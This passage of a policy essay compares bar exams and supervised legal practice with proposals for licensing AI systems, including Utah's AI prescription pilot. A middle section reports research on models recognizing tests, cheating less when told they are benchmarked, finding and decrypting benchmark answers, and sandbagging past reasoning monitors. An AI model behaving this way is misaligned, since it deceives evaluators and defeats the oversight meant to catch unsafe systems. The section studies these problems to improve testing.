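Under Bergman and colleagues' plan, the exam comes before supervised work. Jabbour and colleagues report that GPT-4 and other advanced models had already scored far above the human average on medical licensing exams, and GPT-5's score of 95 percent leaves little doubt that leading models can do well on the general exams. Specialty exams may be harder for some systems, but overall, requiring a score at the human median would exclude few systems built on a leading model.

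Suppose developers submit 100 systems, of which 30 would be unsafe in a clinic. The exam rejects five, including three of the unsafe ones. Of the 95 that go on to supervised work, 27 (28 percent) are unsafe, compared with 30 percent before the exam. The exam would still catch some weak products, such as a cheap small model or one that a developer had damaged while adapting it. Raising the passing score would not help much, because systems that all score around 95 percent differ by only a few questions.

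The clinicians who supervise the systems would therefore have to find nearly all the unsafe ones. Reviewing 2,000 cases would take 333 hours per system, or more than 31,000 hours for 95 systems, and reviewers might still miss rare mistakes. A system that makes a dangerous mistake once in 500 cases would make about four in 2,000, and reviewers would probably notice. But a system that makes one in 5,000 cases has a 67 percent chance of making none during the review. Regulators could use the reviewers' time better by choosing cases in which mistakes are likely or especially harmful, instead of reviewing patients in the order they arrive.

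### The missing study

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) requires for AI what the *Standards* require for human tests, which is evidence for the particular claim and use. For medical AI, that evidence is scarce. Alaa and colleagues looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60 percent tested the models on public question sets based on medical exams. They propose matching exam questions with records of real patients who had similar conditions, then checking whether a model that does well on the questions also diagnoses the patients correctly. In a first trial with hospital data, they found significant gaps between what popular question sets appear to measure and what they actually measure.

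*Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that designers of AI tests check, among other things, criterion validity, or agreement with an outside measure. A fuller study would do this by comparing many systems with a wide spread of scores, including older and smaller models that fail. Testing only the leading models would lead to range restriction, as in the Nevada study.

Researchers can safely study AI systems that fail an exam, because a hospital can run them in the background. Jabbour and colleagues call this a shadowing study, in which evaluators see a system's output but nobody acts on it. For example, 40 systems might each answer newly written exam questions and then work through the same 500 real cases. Physicians would judge each answer on the cases against the patient's eventual diagnosis, without knowing which system had produced it or how that system had scored on the exam.

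If a study of only 40 systems found a correlation of 0.5 between exam scores and good answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. The uncertainty would be greater if many of the systems were built on the same few models. Researchers should also look separately at the systems that pass. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so a strong correlation across all 40 might reflect little more than their age, and a regulator choosing among current systems could find the release date just as useful as the score.

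Some newly licensed physicians should work through the same cases. If a system and a physician with equal exam scores did equally well, that would support the premise that a score means the same thing for both. If the physicians did consistently better, researchers could estimate how much higher a system would need to score to match them, or find that no score was high enough.

Shadowing doesn't test what happens when a patient forgets to mention a symptom, which is where the Oxford participants had trouble. A second stage would therefore randomly assign real patients to some of the systems, with a clinician checking the advice before anyone followed it. In law, researchers could do the same with tenants facing eviction and have housing lawyers review each reply before it went to court. The researchers could record whether the tenant met the deadline, raised the defenses the facts allowed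 and kept the home. Whether a tenant keeps the home depends heavily on the judge and the landlord, so it would take far more cases to detect a difference in that outcome than in the quality of the replies.

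## Leaked questions, repeated attempts and models that recognize a test

The proposed study of 40 AI systems would use newly written exam questions, because a high score means little if a system has already seen the answers. Bar examiners keep their questions secret for the same reason. They also check each candidate's identity, forbid outside help and give everyone the same time, apart from adjustments for disabilities. Some states limit the number of attempts. Examiners of AI systems would need a substitute for each of these rules.

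Ruth shows photo identification so that nobody can take the exam in her place. An AI system needs a closer check, because a developer can change a model and keep its name. In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) gave 60 models 30 sample exams from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies people who test software. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5 dated August 7, 2025, passed all 30. An updated version, called just GPT-5, failed at least one, although it answered more questions correctly overall (985 against 983). The difference in exam results may be luck, but it could still decide which version gets a certificate. An examiner could record the instructions, tools and safeguards built around the model, along with a digital fingerprint of the model itself, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single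 parameter.

The ban on outside help needs more adjustment. A legal assistant that will look up statutes for its users should be able to look them up in the exam too, but it must not be able to find the answer key. Models have already found answers to BrowseComp, a test of how well they find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that BrowseComp answers leak onto the web through academic papers and blog posts, where a model can find them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted its answers. An examiner could prevent this by letting the system search a saved collection of legal sources instead of the live web.

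A time limit barely constrains a computer. A developer could have its model answer every question 50 times, submit the most common answer, and still finish long before Ruth. If the model answers only once for customers, the exam score would overstate the performance they are buying. The sensible substitute is to limit the computing used per question to the amount customers will get.

### Contamination

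Secrecy is harder to replace. Contamination is the presence of test questions or close variants in a model's training data. Developers train their models on much of the public web, so a published exam can end up in the data without anyone intending to cheat. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of new questions on a subject but has memorized the answers to 30 percent of the questions on one particular test. It gets all the memorized questions right and 60 percent of the others:

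0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 60 = 72 percent

If the cut score is 65, the model passes a test it would have failed with new questions. Its score may also be very consistent, since it will give the same memorized answers next time, so a reliability check would not reveal the problem.

One way to check for contamination is to reword the questions. The ISTQB sample exams and their answers are online, so Ul Haq and Cabot retested the two models that had passed all 30 exams. They took questions the models had answered correctly and altered them without changing their meaning, for example by replacing words with synonyms or reordering the options. GPT-5 got 93.6 percent of the 515 altered questions right, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 91.5 percent. More than a third of GPT-5's errors came from a harsher change, in which the researchers replaced every option with a wrong one and added "none of the above."

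The researchers see these results as a sign of strong but not fully robust understanding. The drop from 100 percent doesn't prove memorization, because some of the original right answers may have been lucky guesses. The high scores don't rule it out either, because changing "statements" to "claims" would not confuse a model that remembered the answer instead of the exact wording. All 60 models got the same 15 questions wrong even though the official answers were public, which is better evidence that they had not simply learned the answer key.

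A stronger check is to write new questions on the same topics and give both sets to people who have seen neither. If people score equally well on both sets but a model scores 72 percent on the old one and 60 percent on the new one, contamination is the likely explanation. This takes more work than rewording the old questions, but it can detect a model that has memorized the substance of an answer.

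### Public questions and secret ones

One of the 15 questions that every model got wrong asks for a typical input device for games. The official answer is a touch screen, and a candidate who chooses the joystick or the steering wheel gets no credit. Because ISTQB publishes its sample exams, outsiders can see that this is a poor question, and they can repeat a developer's test to check the score the developer advertises. With a secret exam like the MBE, they have to trust the examiners.

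But a public test loses its value as copies of it enter training data. Bonardi and Branting, who propose certifying legal assistants on public benchmarks, list this contamination among the problems with their approach. A reasonable compromise is to keep each set of questions secret until the exam, then publish it and never use it again. Outsiders can then find mistakes, though only after the results are out, and examiners must keep producing new questions.

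Using an exam even once can leak its questions. Most leading models run on their developers' computers, so an examiner usually has to send the questions to the developer to test a model. The developer's records could then contain the whole exam, whereas a human candidate can remember only a few questions. The examiner could run the model on the examiner's own computers, if the developer agreed, or treat every question as public once a system had answered it.

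Retiring every question would make a human exam harder to equate, because the usual method repeats some secret questions from one version to the next. AI examiners can instead keep several older models whose training ended before either version existed and give both versions to each. The models' parameters stay fixed, so taking the first version doesn't affect their scores on the second. If they score about four points lower on the second version, that version is probably about four points harder.

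### How repeated attempts produce a pass

Ruth's chance of passing was about 16 percent when her true level was one standard error below the cut score. Her chance of failing was therefore 84 percent. If her luck on one attempt has no effect on the next, the chance that she fails five times in a row is 0.84 multiplied by itself five times. The chance of at least one pass is whatever remains. For a chance p of passing each time and n attempts:

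chance of at least one pass = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five attempts: 1 − 0.84⁵ = 1 − 0.42 = 0.58

With 20 attempts: 1 − 0.84²⁰ = 1 − 0.03 = 0.97

Five attempts would take Ruth at least two years, and she would probably learn some law in that time, so she might well deserve to pass on the fifth. A developer can create 20 variants of one model, with small differences in training or instructions, and test them all in an afternoon. If every variant's true ability is one standard error below the passing standard, none deserves to pass, but there is about a 97 percent chance that at least one will. The chance is somewhat lower if all 20 answer the same questions, because the choice of questions then affects their scores in similar ways. For example, an exam with no questions on mortgages would help every variant that is weak on mortgages.

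New questions protect against private selection as well as contamination. The variant that passed the developer's private test by luck will probably pass again if the official exam repeats the same questions, but its chance is back to 16 percent if the questions are new.

They don't help if the developer can make 20 official attempts. The simplest remedy is to make developers register every attempt before it begins, as medical researchers register clinical trials, so that nobody can hide the failures. The register would have to cover all variants of a model, or a developer could enter each one as a new candidate. An authority that sees 19 failures and one pass can treat the pass as probable luck. The authority might also require a second pass on a different version of the exam. This would reduce an undeserving variant's chance of passing from 16 percent to under 3 percent, but it would also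 reduce the chance for a good one, with a true level one standard error above the cut score, from 84 to 71 percent.

A longer exam would be fairer to good systems. Sixteen times as many questions of the same kind would cut the standard error to a quarter, so an undeserving variant would fall four standard errors short. It would pass about once in 30,000 attempts, and its chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts would be less than 0.1 percent. A model could easily answer 3,200 multiple-choice questions at one sitting, which no person could do, but people would have to write 3,200 new questions each time.

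By the same arithmetic, a candidate two standard errors below the pass mark would have about a 20 percent chance of passing the SQE at least once in ten attempts. The English regulator's view that unlimited attempts would let hardly anyone pass by luck is therefore right for candidates far below the standard, but doubtful for those closer to it.

### Can models tell that they are being tested?

Ruth always knows when she is taking an exam. This doesn't make her result less useful to the examiners, because it gives her a reason to do her best but won't help her remember the rule on late delivery. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is a bigger problem because many tests of AI systems measure conduct instead of knowledge. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes safety evaluations, which measure a model's propensity to cause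 or contribute to harm, from tests of a specific capability. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a safety evaluation, the result doesn't show how it behaves elsewhere.

Recent models are fairly good at recognizing tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of AI systems being tested from 333 records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model would rate the test record as more test-like about 89 percent of the time. Within each company's family of models, the newest scored highest.

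These scores measure how well models can detect a test, not how often they consider unprompted whether they are in one. What models write is a poor guide to how often they consider it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open models a test of honesty. At least 93.9 percent of each model's responses contained no sign that it thought it was being tested. Yet measurements of the models' internal activity could partly separate test questions from ordinary conversation, so a model that never mentions a test may still have detected it.

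Developers look for evaluation awareness in their models and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used another model to judge, from internal evidence, whether awareness of a test had shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it apparently had in 43 percent of the audit records, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema criticizes the card for giving little information on whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious gap because the 43 percent could reflect many trivial changes or many important ones. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested.

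Outside evaluators have had trouble drawing conclusions about such models. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 deceived less partly because it knew it was being tested, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Heidari and colleagues describe a later case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

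### Does recognizing a test change behavior?

Recognizing a test sometimes changes how a model behaves, but the effect varies a lot between models. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, compare it to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behavior because someone is watching. They point out that a model might behave better to pass the test, or comply more readily with a harmful request because nothing seems to be at stake. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites a study of open models in which similar changes had at most a small effect on their answers.

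In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small experiment that gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a chance to cheat on a task. When the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark of behavior, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent of runs, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers only one task and one change to the instructions, picked as the most "telling" change from an earlier post. Still, an examiner who had seen only the 7 percent figure would have greatly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheats on that task when the instructions don't mention a benchmark.

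Hsu and Arnesen (2026), two OpenAI researchers, found a gap in the opposite direction. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' conduct in safety tests with their conduct in similar real situations, such as meeting a warning or a restriction partway through a long task, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured moved the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The models that most often stated a wrong guess about a test's purpose also had the largest gaps, so a model can apparently fail a conduct test because it has misunderstood what the examiner wants.

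Recognizing a test changes scores in different directions and by different amounts from model to model, so examiners can't apply one correction to all models, as they can for a hard set of questions. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and real use directly. This is a better approach, but it requires records of real use, which a new system applying for its first license may not have.

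Examiners can also try to make models less likely to recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys ways to do this, including making tests resemble real use and keeping information about tests out of training data. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, argues for the second option but concedes that the case rests mostly on intuition, and wants more experiments before making a formal recommendation. Keeping this information out of training data would also extend the conflict over secrecy from test questions to test methods, because researchers publish their methods so that others can check their work, and those papers can become training data for the next model.

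Examiners could instead accept that models will recognize tests and ask developers to train them to behave the same way whether or not they are being tested. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its published principles, and also asks it to act as if the consequences may be real. If the training worked, evaluation awareness would stop mattering, but nobody could confirm this from test results alone.

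### Ability, conduct and deliberate failure

Bar examiners face the same problem when they test conduct. Ruth can explain in an ethics essay that a lawyer must never borrow a client's money, even if she intends to do it herself. The character check relies on her past, including things she did when she had no reason to think a bar examiner would ask about them. Human licensing has never depended on an exam to show how candidates behave when nobody is watching, and an exam for AI systems is unlikely to show how they behave unobserved either.

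Tests of ability are much less affected when a model recognizes them. If the questions on a bar exam are new and the model has no access to the answers, it still has to work them out. It might try harder than it would for an ordinary user, just as a human candidate might try harder in an exam than at work. Its score could therefore overstate its usual performance, but would still show what it can do.

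A low score is less trustworthy because a model can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This hardly matters for a license to give legal advice, since a system that hides its legal ability won't get one. But sandbagging could defeat the tests for dangerous capabilities that S. 2938 would require.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected by monitors that read the reasoning it writes before answering. This shows that the model can conceal an ability, but not that it tends to do so without instructions. OpenAI's other tests found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, but those tests measure conduct, and OpenAI lists the model's awareness of being tested among their limitations.

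Examiners can catch crude deliberate underperformance with arithmetic. A model that guesses at random should get about 50 of 200 four-option questions right, with a standard deviation of about 6. If a model gets only 30, it almost certainly could identify many of the right answers and avoided them. This check would miss a model that deliberately scored about 50. Examiners could then train a copy of the model on a few similar questions, far too few to teach the subject, and test it again. If its score jumped, the model probably had the ability all along. If the score stayed low, examiners would have better grounds for believing it, though a model might also resist the training.

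## What happens after the license is granted

A bar exam can't show how a lawyer will treat clients when unsupervised, so the profession has other controls, most of which apply after admission. Oregon State Bar's *Justice for the People* reports that in 2025 Oregon admitted 311 lawyers through its exam, 304 who already held a license in another state, and 49 who had qualified through supervised work. The lawyers licensed in other states had presumably passed an exam, some of them decades earlier, so Oregon was relying partly on their record since then.

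### Controls on a practicing lawyer

A new model has no past for a character check to examine, but a regulator could ask whether its developer has concealed accidents or misreported test results. That would keep out some dishonest companies, though an honest company can also build a model with a dangerous flaw.

A lawyer's duties of secrecy and loyalty are harder to apply to an AI model. A lawyer advising a buyer whose goods came late can't also advise the supplier, but one model might advise both in the same afternoon. Whether that harms either client depends on what the company running the system stores and whether information from one conversation can reach the other. The duty would have to fall on that company, because it controls the data and the instructions.

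If Ruth misses a deadline, her client can sue her for malpractice, and her insurer will usually pay. A model has no money, so a court can only order the developer or the institution using it to pay. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, says in the law school's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't worked out who is liable, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic, the company whose AI system renews prescriptions in Utah, says it has the first malpractice policy for AI.

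Oregon lawyers must keep taking courses, but they don't have to retake the bar exam. Bressman and colleagues want stricter rules for medical AI. According to Penn LDI, a developer would repeat the system's tests every year and report how it had performed with patients. Retesting is more practical for a model than for a lawyer with a full caseload. But a model that does badly won't improve until the developer changes it, so the requirement regulates the developer as well as the model.

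The last control is discipline. In 2025 Oregon disbarred two lawyers, accepted four resignations that count as disbarment, suspended 24 lawyers, and reprimanded or admonished 22. Of the people sanctioned, 45 percent had an earlier sanction. The Oregon State Bar describes this level of repeat offending as low, but it is high given how few lawyers ever face discipline. An earlier sanction is probably a much better warning sign than a low exam score.

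Disbarment removes one lawyer and warns the others. A regulator could remove an AI system more thoroughly, since one order can stop every copy, but it might hesitate because the order would immediately leave all the system's users without help. A ban could influence only the people who build and use such systems. A developer would lose little if it could alter a banned model slightly and release it under a new name, so a ban should cover the model's successors until they pass the full test.

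Bressman and colleagues also suggest milder penalties. A digital licensing board could put a system on probation, or order its developer to fix it or add safeguards. The board would publish a database of disciplined models and the plans for correcting them. A hospital could switch the system off on its own premises without waiting for the board. Their proposal is weaker against a hospital that lets a restricted system work unsupervised, although a regulator could withdraw that hospital's permission to use such systems.

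### When a changed model needs a new test

Ruth may forget some law or start drinking, but she is still the same person, and her license and record stay with her. An AI system can change much more abruptly. Its developer may update the model, the company selling it may rewrite its instructions, or a clinic may connect it to a different drug database. Any of these changes can alter its advice, so the regulator needs a rule about which ones require a new test.

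| Rule | What it achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Full retest after every change | Every version in use has passed | Urgent fixes wait, and reviewers have constant work |
| Full retest once a year | Developers can plan for it | Patients may use untested versions for months |
| Full retest after major changes | Small fixes go out quickly | Someone must define "major," and one new instruction can matter more than a new model |
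| No changes allowed | The tested system is the one in use | Known flaws remain and knowledge goes out of date |
| Short test after every change, full retest once a year | Large declines come to light quickly | Rare errors may go unnoticed until the full test |

The last rule is probably the best compromise, but a short test can miss a lot. Suppose a system makes errors in 1 percent of cases, and the regulator tests each update on 1,000 new cases and holds it back if it makes 16 or more errors. About 1 in 20 updates that left the error rate unchanged would fail by chance. An update that doubled the error rate to 2 percent would still pass about 15 percent of the time.

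The amount of work depends on who grades the answers. A computer can check 1,000 answers against a key with almost no human labor. If clinicians have to judge them at ten minutes each, grading takes 167 hours per update. Twelve updates a year would take 2,000 hours, roughly one clinician's full working year.

Safety fixes need an exception to any of these rules. If a system has started recommending a dangerous dose, the company should be able to correct it at once and have it take the short test within a few days. The company should also keep the previous version ready in case the correction causes a worse problem.

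### One error and a thousand clients

Suppose 1,000 lawyers each serve one tenant facing eviction. Each lawyer has a 1 percent chance of wrongly believing that a tenant has 14 days to reply when the law allows seven. If the lawyers make this mistake independently, the expected number of tenants affected is 10. Now suppose that one model serves all 1,000 tenants and has a 1 percent chance of containing the same error. The expected number is still 10, but the model gives everyone the right deadline or everyone the wrong one. The standard deviations are very different:

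1,000 lawyers: √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) = about 3

one model: 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = about 99

With the lawyers, between 4 and 16 tenants will usually get the wrong deadline. With the model, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody will and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 will.

This affects how much malpractice insurance is needed. If each mistake costs $10,000, the average loss is $100,000 in both cases. An insurer with $200,000 set aside could almost always pay for the lawyers' mistakes, but the model's insurer would need $10 million. A licensing authority should therefore base the required insurance on the worst plausible case, because if that case occurred, a developer insured for the average loss could not pay most of its victims.

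Real lawyers are not fully independent, since they learn from the same textbooks and copy the same forms. If r is the correlation between any two lawyers' errors, n the number of lawyers and p each one's chance of error, then:

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

A correlation of only 0.1 between the lawyers' errors would raise their standard deviation from 3 to about 32. Dividing the tenants equally among five independent models would lower the models' standard deviation from 99 to about 44. But five products built on the same underlying model might all share its error, so a regulator can't judge the risk by the number of products.

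A shared error does have one advantage, because a single correction fixes it for every later client, while ten mistaken lawyers would each have to find out separately. Many identical complaints are also easier to notice than a few scattered ones, if one office receives them all and acts quickly. In 2025, Oregon's intake office took an average of 92 days to decide what to do about an inquiry. In that time, a model advising 1,000 tenants a day would advise another 92,000 tenants.

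### Supervised practice returns to law

One way to limit such damage is to start with few clients and close supervision. The states that have brought supervised work back into lawyer licensing did so for other reasons, such as doubts about the bar exam and a shortage of lawyers.

Oregon's program, which opened in May 2024, lets law graduates qualify without the bar exam. According to the Oregon State Bar, they must work 675 hours under a licensed lawyer and submit eight pieces of written work and records of two client meetings and two negotiations. The state's bar examiners grade the portfolio, so the supervisor does not decide who passes. A supervisor must have been licensed for several years, normally with no record of public discipline, and can't be a close relative of the candidate. The employer must provide malpractice coverage and pay the candidate as much as other recent graduates,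 whereas many nineteenth-century clerks had none of these protections.

ABA Journal's *As new licensure pathways crop up, how are they doing?* reports early results from Oregon's program. By January 2026, 205 people had applied and Oregon had accepted 194. By early 2026, 49 had become fully licensed. This took them almost a year on average, although the designers had planned for six to eight months. Deborah Jones Merritt, a volunteer adviser to Oregon on the program, said it was no "rubber-stamp." Graders found that 1,080 of 1,333 pieces of work (81 percent) met the standard and 156 did not, and they rejected the other 97 as inappropriate.

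The grading supports her, since almost a fifth of the work did not count. But candidates help choose what they submit and can send in another piece if one falls short, so the portfolio may show their better work more than their ordinary work.

*New Pathways to Practice* (Pampena, 2026) describes Bayley Rea, who studied for the bar exam in intensive care units while her father was ill. Two weeks after he died, she learned that she had failed. She later completed the Oregon program in about seven months at a firm in a town of about 7,000 people. Her supervisor, Molly Tucker Hasenbank, compared supervising to carrying one and a half caseloads, and reviewed everything Rea drafted because "it's still my name and bar license going on it."

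The firm also had trouble attracting lawyers and hoped Rea would stay, which she did. So her supervisor had a reason to want her to pass as well as a reason to be strict. Outside graders are useful because they don't have that reason to want a candidate to pass.

Nevada is relying more on exams, and candidates must pass each of the three parts of its new system separately. Students first take a 100-question multiple-choice exam during law school. ABA Journal's *Large majority of test-takers pass first step* reports that 76 percent passed it the first time Nevada gave it. After graduation they take three two-hour performance tests, which begin in January 2027. They also need 60 hours of supervised work with clients, less than a tenth of Oregon's requirement. Those hours introduce students to clients but are too few to show reliably how well they would serve them.

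Other states have tried different combinations. In South Dakota, nine law students did 500 hours of supervised public service, and all completed their portfolios. The law school's dean, Neil Fulton, described the competence rules as "squishy." Arizona lets people who narrowly failed the bar exam work under supervision for two years. The supervisor judges the quality of their work, but a judge or a lawyer outside the firm must also sign off. By early March 2026, 14 people had finished their first year in the Arizona program without reported problems.

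California ran earlier programs without portfolios. *Practice-Ready Licensing* (The Practice, 2024) reports a 2022 survey in which more than two-thirds of supervisors said that candidates' mistakes had caused no problem at all, and 4.4 percent said that mistakes concerned them to a great extent. Only 32 percent of supervisors replied, and they could report only the mistakes they had noticed. Nearly 10 percent of candidates reported harassment or discrimination, though most of them described the resulting difficulties as small or moderate. *Practice-Ready Licensing* argues for supervised practice and cites the survey as strong support, but the survey is better evidence that lawyers are willing to supervise than that they can tell who is competent.

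None of these results shows how well the new lawyers will serve clients. Disciplinary records won't help for years, because few lawyers face public discipline in their first decade. States could get an earlier answer by asking judges and clients to rate lawyers admitted by each route, without telling them which route each lawyer took.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone further than any other state in testing supervised work for AI. In January 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) made a 12-month agreement with Doctronic. According to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026), a patient requests a prescription renewal online, and the system asks about the patient's medication and history, checks a national pharmacy database, and then renews the prescription or refers the patient to a physician.

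The system can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It may not start a new prescription, change the treatment, or renew controlled substances, and Doctronic also left out injections. The company operates under a contract with the state, not a license. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the state promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract. If Doctronic broke the contract, it would lose that protection. The state can also modify or cancel the pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks, as News From The States reports.

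The pilot has three stages. In the first, a physician must approve every renewal. In the second, the company checks 10 percent of cases, and in the third it checks a random sample. If a flaw affected one renewal in 100, there would be about ten flawed renewals in every 1,000, and reviewers in the second stage would expect to see only one of them.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the physician asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97 percent of cases. The system referred the other 28 percent of requests to a physician. Reviewers considered 69 percent of these referrals appropriate and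 the rest overly cautious.

These figures are encouraging, but they come from a small sample and from Doctronic's own physicians. The second opinion could raise the approval rate but not lower it, because a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had not accepted the system's recommendation. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new heart problem and the system didn't ask about it, the physicians could agree with a wrong recommendation. Patients in the Oxford trial often left out important symptoms.

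A patient's existing medical record would fill some of these gaps. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to this record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists stronger health-record requirements among the changes to the pilot. The state also removed one drug from the list, clarified who is liable and arranged for an outside party to check Doctronic's data.

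The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had asked for more in April 2026, when it called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterward. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine also requires "judgment, context, and accountability."

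The state refused to suspend the pilot, saying a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the charge of immediate danger, but not the critics' objection to the later stages, when most renewals will go out without a physician's review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, but that outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later.

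Utah set explicit standards for a second company, Legion, whose system renews prescriptions for certain psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce says physicians must agree with the system in more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. They must then agree in more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, which they review after the fact. Doctronic's 91 percent and 97 percent would both miss the first standard. The two systems handle different drugs, and disagreements may be counted differently for each, but the comparison suggests either that Legion's standard is very demanding or that the evidence for Doctronic is still weak.

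The Legion agreement also requires the system to refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. The agreement leaves patients free to sue if the system harms them.

Mello considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low-risk but warns that permission for one use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah already had four such pilots by October and that two large health systems had signed on. The state's slides mention about 40 more proposals. Federal regulators may not slow this expansion, since the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

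### Would an AI residency repeat the faults of clerkship?

Bressman and colleagues call their supervised hospital stage an AI "residency," after the years that new physicians spend training in hospitals. Utah's slides list a similar "digital residency" as one of several long-term possibilities. A human resident learns from each case, as a law clerk was supposed to do. A model with fixed parameters doesn't learn from its cases in any lasting way unless the developer uses the results to change it, and those results then describe the version before the change.

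Doctronic's data show how this could happen. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since reviewers had found it overly cautious. That would help patients who now wait unnecessarily for a physician, but it would also make the system less cautious than the version physicians reviewed. The safest course is to use one group of cases to improve the system, then stop changing it and judge it on the next group.

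The lawyers who trained clerks profited from the clerks' labor and had little time to teach them. An AI residency could have both problems. A hospital that has paid for a system to save time has a reason to approve its work quickly, and a busy clinician may click "agree" without reading closely. Doctronic employs the reviewers of its system. Their own medical licenses give them a reason to be careful, but their employer wants the system to pass. The required measurements may also encourage approval. According to the National Law Review, these include patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes, and patients are unlikely to be pleased when the system refuses a renewal.

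Supervision of AI could still be much better than clerkship, because a computer can record everything it does. Nobody kept a full account of what a clerk drafted or how often his mentor corrected it. The log for an AI system should include its exact version, its instructions and connected tools, what the patient wrote, what the system recommended and what the reviewer changed. The state should hold a copy so the company can't leave out the failures.

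Some reviewers should decide each case before they see the system's recommendation, since people are easily influenced by an answer already on the screen. A second physician should check a random sample of all cases, including those where the first physician agreed with the system. For some patients, reviewers should also obtain the full medical record or call the patient, because the log contains only the information the system collected.

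An auditor can also test the reviewers by mixing invented cases with known errors into the real ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted errors, or 90 percent, and finds 18 errors in the real cases. The real cases then probably contain about 20 errors. If the reviewer catches only half of the planted errors, the estimate rises to 36, and the state has good reason to replace the reviewer.

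Developers could pay for the reviews through a fee to the state, which would hire the reviewers and assign them to systems at random. That way, no reviewer's job would depend on whether a particular system passed.

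## Who controls the gate, and who is kept out

An examiner who works for an AI company has a reason to pass its system. Established lawyers who set the terms of entry have a reason to keep out newcomers who would compete with them. Some acted on it when they ended diploma privilege, which had let law graduates practice without a bar exam. But their motive doesn't show that the exam was a bad idea, because a rule that benefits established lawyers may also protect the public.

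### How diploma privilege ended

New York City's bar association campaigned against diploma privilege in the 1870s. It complained that law courses were too short, but according to JURIST, its members also talked of keeping out the "unworthy," which could mean people who knew no law or people from the wrong background.

By the early twentieth century, many new law schools held evening classes and served working-class, immigrant and minority students. According to Markovic, the profession's mostly white Protestant leaders called these schools "irredeemably low-grade" and blamed them for overcrowding the profession. In 1921 the American Bar Association condemned diploma privilege and said every candidate should face an exam "by public authority." The Association of American Law Schools took the same position a few years later.

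Only two evening schools ever had the diploma privilege, and neither kept it for long. Bar leaders worried more about which other schools might get it. In 1932 the dean of the University of Pennsylvania's law school warned that "any Tom, Dick, or Harry" could open a school and send its graduates straight into practice. Many bar leaders thought graduates of good schools did not need the exam. But in 1938 the president of the law schools' association said that accredited schools had to oppose the privilege because they feared states would not limit it to good schools.

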